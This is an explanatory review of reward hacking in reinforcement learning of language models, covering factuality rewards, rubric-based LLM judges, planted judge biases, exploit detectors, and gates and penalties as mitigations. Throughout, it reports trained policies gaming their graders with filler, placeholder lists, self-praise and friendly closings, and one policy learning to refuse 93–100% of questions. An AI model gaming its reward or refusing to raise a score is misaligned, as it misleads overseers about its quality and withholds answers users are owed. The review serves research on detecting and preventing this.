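They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of these terms. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

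| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

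The number of supported claims rose under the precision reward, so these answers did not become less detailed. In online training, the model exploited the reward by producing irrelevant content. The detail term made this problem worse, and the relevance term largely removed it.

One likely reason is the extra 1 in the denominator, which the team added to avoid dividing by zero. A single true claim scores only $1/2$, while 10 score $10/11 \approx 0.91$ and 30 score $30/31 \approx 0.97$, so the "precision" reward already favored detail. Fine-tuning the model on its most precise answers did push it towards brevity, cutting the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. The study had no human evaluation, so both the precision gains and the win rates rest on automatic scoring.

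### Filler, refusals and one-word answers

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five. They then used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored the resulting models the same way. The table shows the results for biographies. In the last column, claims that a language model judged irrelevant to the prompt receive no credit.

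| Model | Claims per answer | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Amatya and colleagues call supported but irrelevant claims filler. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims, but the results don't show that training produced the filler. Every model that answered at length included filler in 36% to 46% of its biographies, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. The FactGRPO run is also a weak test of whether the original gains were real, because it covered only about a tenth of the published training steps and updated a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model.

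KnowRL shows how a score can reward refusing to answer. Its correctness term pays +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, an attempt earns on average

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

which is less than the 1 point for refusing whenever $p < 2/3$. With the settings in the published code, or without the initial fine-tuning on examples, the policy ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the time. With the fine-tuning and the paper's own settings, refusals stayed near 0.2% over 150 steps, so a bad incentive doesn't always take hold in a short run.

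KnowRL's released checkpoint had learned to refuse questions. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, its refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its number of right answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that measure leaves out refusals.

FAITH has the highest precision in the table because it answers almost every biography prompt in a word or two. The main cause seems to be fine-tuning on short quiz answers before reinforcement learning, which cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. Reinforcement learning did not make the biographies longer again, and its reward model can accept an incomplete answer.

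Scoring errors also limit what these comparisons can show. Two authors labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The relevance filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the true amount of filler is probably lower than reported. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points, a bigger change than any training method made to the long answers.

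### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaces partial credit with a binary reward. A verifier reads the whole response alongside retrieved documents and gives a reward of 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

This greatly increases the penalty for a doubtful claim. An answer with ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, is entirely correct $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time. Adding a claim that is 60% likely to be true cuts this to 36%. Under a precision reward, the same addition would only lower the expected score from 0.95 to 0.92. Padding an answer with safe facts also can't make up for an error.

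They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO using either this reward or VeriScore.

| Measure | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers, with refusals allowed | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

Under the binary reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so the policy had mostly removed wrong claims. The policy trained on VeriScore wrote vaguer answers and added irrelevant facts.

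The binary reward is also easy to exploit, because a very short answer rarely contradicts anything. In one comparison, the policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers with a KL penalty of 0.001, but raising the penalty to 0.003 prevented this. A KL penalty can therefore prevent reward hacking in some settings, even though it failed in the study by Pham and colleagues.

The KL penalty may also explain how this policy learned when to refuse. A right answer and "I don't know" both earn 1, so the best policy under the penalty multiplies their starting probabilities by the same factor, which keeps their ratio the same. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 38% of the time and refuses 2% of the time. If training removed all the wrong answers and kept that ratio, the policy would answer correctly 95% of the time. On a question that the starting model answers correctly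 1% of the time and refuses 2% of the time, the trained policy would refuse two-thirds of the time.

The results roughly fit this account. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the policy refused to answer 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a guess, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so training had not erased the facts it had learned.

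Because the verifier looks only for contradictions, an invented detail about an obscure person can still earn full reward if no retrieved document mentions it. But the team's alternatives did worse. A pass-or-fail version of VeriScore still hurt answer quality, and rewarding the share of claims without contradictions led to true but less relevant statements.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) later used both as baselines for their own method in *Only Say What You Know*. They found almost no difference between the two rewards in average VeriScore F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims up to a target.

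| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

On the two smaller Qwen models, neither reward clearly improved on the starting model. These results don't show which reward is better, because F1 doesn't measure relevance. It could not have shown the loss of answer quality that Chen, Asai and colleagues found with the VeriScore reward.

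## How rubric judges are gamed

Medical advice or a scientific explanation has to pass many different tests, whereas a factuality check applies the same test to every claim. Developers therefore write a rubric for each prompt and have an LLM judge mark each criterion as met or not met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned these marks into a reward for GRPO, with each criterion as a sub-reward. In every experiment in this section, the judge reads only the finished response, so none of them measures the scoring of reasoning steps or tool calls.

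### From marks to a reward

If $g_k$ is 1 when the judge marks criterion $k$ as met and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is its weight, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. They worded the pitfalls as things the answer avoids, so meeting a pitfall criterion adds to the reward.

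Suppose someone writes, "I twisted my ankle yesterday and can't put any weight on it. What should I do?" Here is an invented rubric with those weights, applied to three answers.

| Criterion | Weight | X-ray and first aid | X-ray only | First aid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to get an X-ray today | 1.0 | met | met | not met |
| Recommends rest, ice and raising the foot | 0.7 | met | not met | met |
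| Gives a typical recovery time | 0.3 | not met | not met | met |
| Avoids telling the person to walk on it | 0.9 | met | met | met |
| **Reward** | | **0.90** | **0.66** | **0.66** |

The first-aid answer leaves out the most important instruction but scores the same as the X-ray-only answer, because first aid and a recovery time are together worth 1.0. Under a weighted sum, a policy can make up for missing an essential item by satisfying easier ones.

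Instead of marking each criterion separately, a judge can read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10. This method did best overall in the tests by Gunjal and colleagues, but most later work adds up separate marks.

### A training judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. In each run, a single judge supplied the reward. The team used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 only for evaluation. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

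The training reward from the weak judge kept rising almost to the end of the run. In medicine, the panel's score for the same policy rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then levelled off and finished at 0.360. On HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench and stayed close to it. By these measures, the policy trained with the weak judge still ended better than it started, but the later part of the run made it worse.

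### The exploitation rate

An average score doesn't show which credits were undeserved. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked at what the policy had just learned to get credit for. Every 25 training steps, they had it answer 300 test prompts and recorded two things for each criterion:

- $N = 1$ if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint.
- $J = 1$ if all three panel members say the response does not meet it.

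The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects, weighted by importance:

$$E = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria, and the panel accepts four, rejects four and splits on two, the rate is 40% because only the four rejections count. Counting split votes as acceptable makes the measure conservative.

| Prompts | Weak judge | Strong judge |
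|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15% to 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19% to 28% |

By the end, the policy trained under the weak judge was mostly learning how to earn undeserved credit. Using a larger policy didn't help. With 14 or 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger policies also earned higher scores from the panel.

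The rate can rise because undeserved credits become more common or because real gains become rarer. Both probably happened here, since the number of undeserved credits grew and the panel's score flattened. A steady rate isn't harmless either, since roughly a fifth of the new credits in medicine were undeserved even with the strong judge.

The panel members may make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that nine frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes. The comparison of the panel with human graders used responses from other models, and the study ran each configuration only once.

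Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, another Scale AI study, found the same divergence with a different policy and a single stronger judge instead of a panel. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score it on a hard subset of HealthBench. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The disagreement was almost entirely in one direction. GPT-4o-mini rejected at most 3.1% of criteria that Claude accepted. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. (Their remedy was to drop some criteria at random during training.)

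### Three errors that earn undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from their four main runs and sorted them by cause. The example criteria and answers below are invented, but the categories and shares are theirs.

| The judge's error | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Advises an X-ray and explains that a bone may be broken | "Get an X-ray today." |
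| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Tells the person to keep weight off the foot | "Raise the foot on a pillow in the evening." |
| Accepts a related idea or the general topic | 29.4% | Says that a mild sprain usually heals within a few weeks | "Recovery times vary from person to person." |

The most common failure, at 32.9%, was marking a two-part criterion as met when the response satisfied only one part. The grading prompt already required the response to satisfy the whole criterion, so clearer instructions alone may not fix this. Splitting such criteria in two probably would, but it wouldn't stop the judge from inferring things that weren't in the response.

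The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors are a general limitation of rubric grading, not a quirk of one model. Their method may exaggerate the similarity, because GPT-5.4 first explained each failure in one sentence, under instructions to describe only the logical structure and never the subject. A smaller model then sorted those sentences.

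If a judge wrongly gives an answer credit for one rubric criterion, training can reinforce that answer instead of discouraging it. Suppose the first-aid answer above ends with "see a doctor if it hasn't healed in a month", and the judge accepts this as advice to get an X-ray today. The answer's reward rises from 0.66 to 1.00, the highest of the three. Its GRPO advantage rises from −0.58 to +0.84, so training now reinforces an answer that could leave a broken ankle untreated.

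*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the content the rubric requires. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the policy model to ask where the patient lives. Its response states only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

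They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the credited criterion, leaving only the generic statements. As a control, they had it delete the generic statements and keep the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
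| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, removing the content a criterion required reduced credit by only 11 percentage points more than removing filler did. The figures show that most of the credits this policy had earned did not depend on the required content. They are not error rates for good responses, because some of the original credits may have been undeserved, leaving little relevant content to remove.

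### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A judge that applies its rubric perfectly can still reward a bad answer if the rubric omits something. In an example from *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for the capital of France names Paris but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks. The paper's method searches for such answers before training and revises the rubric to catch them.

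Mahmoud and colleagues found this fault in the medical run with the strong judge, where judging errors were less common. The panel members compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why.

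| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training with the strong judge reduced the damage. The overall rating fell about half as much as with the weak judge in medicine, and less than a fifth as much in science. Even so, when judges had no rubric, the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original model.

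The judges' prompt also biased them against a policy that writes more, because it told them to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Judges without a rubric can also disagree sharply. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a separate study of rubric rewards, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of science comparisons and another in 90.3%. Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine, so the medical result is better supported.

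### What the rubrics paid for

Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than every way it could be wrong, bloated or off the point. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 medical prompts. They found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out.

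The policy improved on what the rubrics mostly rewarded. During training, the share of inclusion criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The team also compared checkpoints on the same prompt to separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the question. Responses that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more wrong claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims rather than from each claim becoming less reliable.

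This evidence is correlational. The team did not train a second policy on rubrics with more weight on correctness, so it can't say how much of the decline the imbalance caused. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion. The same policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 on HealthBench's prompts, compared with 1.02 on the team's own. This fits the explanation, but differences between the prompts may also contribute to the gap.

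### Whether adding up the marks is to blame

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a different explanation by keeping the wording of every criterion and changing only how the marks are converted into a reward. It trains Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measures coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

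| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When the reward added up the rubric criteria, appropriateness fell by more than half. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Halving the length limit made responses 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

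Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. In the ankle example, suppose the X-ray and the warning against walking form one all-or-nothing group, and first aid and recovery time form another. The first-aid answer then earns $1.0/2.9 = 0.34$, while the X-ray-only answer keeps its 0.66. The answer with both an X-ray and first aid falls to 0.66 because it gives no recovery time. Grouping makes it harder to compensate for a missed essential, but it also discards partial credit.

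In an experiment on the untrained model's answers, adding the name of a relevant item, with no analysis, raised the summed reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore increase its reward by replacing that recommendation with the name of one more item.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it explains only part of the problem. None of these rewards recovered most of the lost appropriateness, and in science, regrouping the unchanged criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. The untrained model's high score also came partly from cautious answers that met few of the detailed requirements. Omissions in the rubric and errors by the training judge, a small model, could both explain some of the remaining loss.

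### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Computing the exploitation rate requires three frontier models to mark every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that needs no judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it can read the rubric.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
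2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each response with the rubric present. Call this $\ell_{\text{rubric}}$.
3. Remove the rubric and compute the same average for the same text, $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$.
4. Average the difference over all responses:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}\big)$$

If every token had a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap would be $\ln 0.40 - \ln 0.50 = -0.22$. A value closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write such responses without the rubric.

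The comparison makes sense only if the responses written with the rubric score well on it, and they did. In medicine, the panel gave the original model 0.75 when it could read the rubric, about twice the best score that a model trained under the weak judge reached without it. Scores for responses written with the rubric also held steady or rose slightly during training, so any narrowing of the gap was not caused by these responses getting worse.

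In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise during training will correlate anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. Under the weak judges, the gap peaked, meaning it came closest to zero, partway through training and then stalled or widened. In every run, the gap's peak was within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score did not reveal the problem.

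The gap was a good guide to when to stop training, but using it made little difference. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, the checkpoint with the smallest gap had a panel score at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint. The checkpoint with the highest training reward scored between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best.

The signal can't detect an incomplete rubric, because the rubric defines the target. Under the strong judges, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a developer who watched only this signal would have seen steady progress, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

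### Planting biases in a judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which faults a judge has or when the policy starts to exploit them. Wang and colleagues, who split a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, built a testbed called CHERRL in which both are known. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores a response against its rubric. A second copy checks for one chosen feature and returns $b = 1$ if it finds it and 0 otherwise. The policy is trained on

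$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

The researchers planted biases towards particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid layout. They trained Qwen3-4B in eight runs, one for each bias on each of two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (instruction-following tasks).

They dated the start of exploitation to the step when the biased score had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. Since the exact thresholds are arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the step that came up most often. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. The last column gives their automatic detector's estimates.

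| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploited from | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 1.02 | step 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | "Feel free" closings | 0.91 | step 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | "Empower" and related words | 1.09 | step 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 0.86 | step 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 | 454 |
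| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 | 482 |
| VerInstruct | Friendly tone | | never | |
| HealthBench | Rigid layout | | never | |

The policy exploited six of the eight biases. Wang and colleagues suggest that the other two features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find, which matches Lyu and colleagues' account of exposure. They also argue that, among the six, exploitation starts sooner when the feature tends to accompany good work, because training reinforces both. This pattern is plausible but rests on six runs, and the two in which exploitation started latest both involved self-praise, which may be slow to appear for other reasons.

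Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made exploitation start earlier, though by less than one might expect. The start moved from step 133 to step 70 for "feel free" and from step 316 to step 262 for the layout.

After finding a feature, the policy seems to have exploited it faster when the feature was easier to produce. When told to write in the required layout, Qwen3-4B succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. The layout also spread much more slowly once exploitation had begun, and changing the size of the bonus had almost no effect on how fast it spread.

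Policies that learned to exploit the judge also did worse on HealthBench than the policy trained on the clean score. Training on the clean score raised the policy from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The policies that learned a friendly tone and "feel free" closings ended at 43.2 and 44.4, slightly above the untrained model.

These planted biases were probably easier to exploit than most natural ones. Each run had only one, and its bonus was worth half of the maximum clean score, whatever the quality of the response. The clean judge also has its own biases, although its scores differed from two authors' scores by an average of only 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

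### Finding the start of an exploit in the logs

The detector is a language-model agent that investigates a finished training run. It can read the prompts, responses, rubrics and visible scores at each step, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late responses, guesses at a shortcut, measures how common that shortcut is at different steps, and narrows down when the shortcut began to spread.

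The detector's estimates of when each exploit began were off by 20 steps on average. The layout run accounts for 82 of the 120 steps of total error, but the estimate for that run was still within the range of starting steps that the 12 thresholds produced. General coding agents given the same logs had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which read a few responses at each of 16 fixed steps and couldn't compare them, missed three of the six exploits. The detector cost about five cents per run.

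The detector can overcome the limits that *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proved for training logs because it uses outside knowledge, such as the fact that "feel free to ask" is not medical advice.

All six runs in the test contained an exploit, so the test doesn't measure the detector's false alarm rate. The detector also had the complete log, including late responses in which the shortcut was obvious, so its accuracy in dating an exploit afterwards is weak evidence of how early it would flag one during training.

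Its explanations were less reliable than its dates. In the friendly-tone run, its date was only seven steps late, but it attributed the problem to padding with comments about the response itself. A developer who trusted that diagnosis might have patched the wrong feature. All the planted exploits also left a visible habit in the text, whereas the policy trained with the strong judge gave answers that were slightly longer, more complete and less accurate, with no single phrase to search for.

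## Constraint checks, gates and penalties

Developers who have found an exploit can write a rule against it. A penalty subtracts points from an output that has a forbidden property. A rejection overrides every other score by setting the reward to zero or dropping the rollout from training. A gate grants a sub-reward only when some condition holds, usually that the final answer is correct.

### The same reward under each design

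Suppose the reward is $0.7C + 0.3P$, where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is a process score between 0 and 1. On a hard problem, an honest attempt has a 10% chance of being correct and an average process score of 0.6. A padded attempt is always wrong, but its process score is 1. The penalty and the rejection in the table rely on a detector that flags 70% of padded attempts and 5% of honest ones.

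| Design | Honest attempt | Padded attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $0.7C + 0.3P$ | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Weighted sum, minus 0.2 if flagged | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Weighted sum, set to 0 if flagged | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Gate, $C(0.7 + 0.3P)$ | 0.088 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, padding gets more reward than an honest attempt on any problem the policy solves less than about 17% of the time. A penalty larger than about 0.08 reverses the order here. The gate works without a detector, so it also covers kinds of padding nobody has anticipated.

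### What a gate costs

A gate gives no credit for good work that ends in a wrong answer. With a 10% success rate, all eight rollouts in a GRPO group fail 43% of the time ($0.9^8$), and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Another 38% of groups contain exactly one correct rollout, whose process score has no effect because GRPO's normalization cancels the size of a lone non-zero reward. The process score therefore affects training in only 19% of groups. Potential-based shaping loses much the same signal.

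The design also depends on the correctness check. If the verifier accepts "{" as an answer, the gate opens for "{". A lucky guess opens the gate too. Random guessing almost never produces a working program, but it picks the better of two answers half the time.

### Gates for code and for tool use

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, used a gate to limit the hacking of a process score in programming. Their policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, wrote its reasoning and then a program. The reward was

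$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\; R_{\text{process}}$$

where $R_{\text{tests}}$ is 1 if the program passes every test, and a trained scorer rates the reasoning from 0 to 1. To train the scorer, a larger model wrote improved and deliberately flawed versions of the same reasoning, and the scorer learned to prefer the better version.

| Training | Average score | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
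|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Format and tests | 54.9 | 58.5 | 15.1 | 9.7 |
| Format, tests and gated process score | 58.5 | 68.3 | 20.8 | 9.7 |

The average covers several coding benchmarks, and the last three columns come from one of them, LiveCodeBench. The gated process score helped on easy and medium problems but not on hard ones. A gate that rarely opens on hard problems would produce this pattern, although the columns cover test problems, not training problems.

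The gains are notable because the scorer was weak. On 219 pairs of reasoning texts that people had checked, its best version picked the better text only 62.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Under a gate, a mistaken process score can only change the ranking of programs that already work. When every rollout in a group passes the tests, though, the update depends only on the process score and the format, so a policy could still learn to write impressive reasoning before programs it would have got right anyway.

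Fan and colleagues argue that a plain sum would let the policy raise its process score without writing better code. The table compares the gated score only with no process score, so it doesn't test this claim. Their data also contain the opposite problem, in which sound reasoning leads to a program that fails because of a missing import, and the gate gives no reward for that reasoning.

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared a gated sub-reward with an ungated one. The policy being trained is itself a judge that reads two long answers to a question, can search Wikipedia, arXiv or medical papers for evidence, and then picks the better one. It received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and, only if the verdict was correct, up to 0.5 more for choosing the right tools.

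| Reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Avoided the tools, wrote shorter responses and judged less accurately |
| Verdict plus ungated tool reward | Searched far too much, in training and in evaluation |
| Verdict plus gated tool reward | Neither problem |

This is some of the most direct evidence on gating an intermediate output, though Hu and colleagues describe the search behaviour without reporting how often it occurred. Doubling the weight of the gated tool reward made no statistically significant difference.

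The gate was also fairly weak. A policy that guesses the verdict is right half the time, so a pointless search with the right tool would still earn an average of 0.25 extra, compared with 0.5 without the gate. Halving the incentive was apparently enough here, perhaps because useful searches also raised the chance of the main reward.

### Penalties for malformed reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, used penalties against two habits of models answering multiple-choice medical questions. Some responses stated the answer inside the reasoning tags without any reasoning. Others put the reasoning before the tags, where the instructions did not allow it. The reward was

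$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{leak}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. $P_{\text{leak}}$ penalizes reasoning that resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is". A small model measures the similarity, and the penalty equals that similarity if it exceeds a threshold. $P_{\text{structure}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning tag.

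If the similarity is 0.8, a correct answer without reasoning earns $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, which is less than a correct answer with reasoning earns but more than a wrong answer with reasoning does. A policy that always skipped the reasoning and was right 40% of the time would average a reward of zero.

They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested each on 200 questions from the same exam collection and 200 from another source. The table compares these models with ones trained without the penalties. "Hacking" is the share of responses that show either habit.

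| Model and test | Hacking, no penalties | Hacking, penalties | Accuracy, no penalties | Accuracy, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same source | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, other source | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, same source | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, other source | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen. For Llama, the benefit did not carry over to questions from the other source, where hacking rose slightly and accuracy fell.

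The penalties and the hacking measurements used the same rules, so the drops in measured hacking show that the policies obeyed the rules, but not that they reasoned better. Most of the change may also come from the simpler rule, which penalizes too much text before the tag. In a separate comparison, the share of responses that broke this rule fell from 13% to 2% with the penalties, while leaked answers were already at 1% or less without them. Fifteen people preferred the penalized Llama model's responses to the untrained model's more than five times as often as the reverse, but that comparison also reflects all the other training.

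### Criteria against known artifacts

A developer who uses a rubric can add the forbidden property as another criterion. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdvancedIF* when they trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Their judge read whole responses. The model's score on their benchmark rose by 6.7 percentage points, but their method also included a trained rubric writer and a fine-tuned judge, so this figure doesn't measure what the extra criteria contributed.

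The effect of such a criterion depends on how the reward combines the marks. In the testbed that Wang and colleagues built, self-praise added a bonus of 0.5 to a clean score between 0 and 1. If the designer adds the criterion "does not praise itself" and gives it a share $s$ of the rubric's total weight, self-praise lowers the score by $s$ but still adds 0.5, so the criterion would need half of the total weight just to cancel the bonus. Setting the whole reward to zero for self-praise would work at any weight. Either way, the judge has to recognize self-praise, and a judge that scores self-praise highly may be a poor choice for detecting it. A separate judge that checks only for self-praise is probably safer.

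### Penalizing several features at once

A rule against one feature leaves the others alone. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared a length penalty with broader repairs on models that had already learned to hack a preference model. All the scores are for whole responses. Their method has four steps:

1. Compare the hacked model's responses with those of the model before preference training, and train a new reward model that explains the difference.
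2. Split that reward into a sum of many small features, such as restating a point or adding needless caveats.
3. Mark the features that contribute unusually much to the reward of known hacked responses. This takes roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples.
4. Retrain the model with the marked features ignored, penalized or capped.

The cap limits the average contribution of the marked features. A penalty enforces the cap, automatically growing while the average is above the limit and shrinking while it is below.

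| Repair | Proxy reward minus reference reward | Reference reward | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 3.52 | 23.4% |
| Length penalty | 1.32 | 3.85 | 16.8% |
| Marked features ignored | 0.62 | 4.21 | 10.8% |
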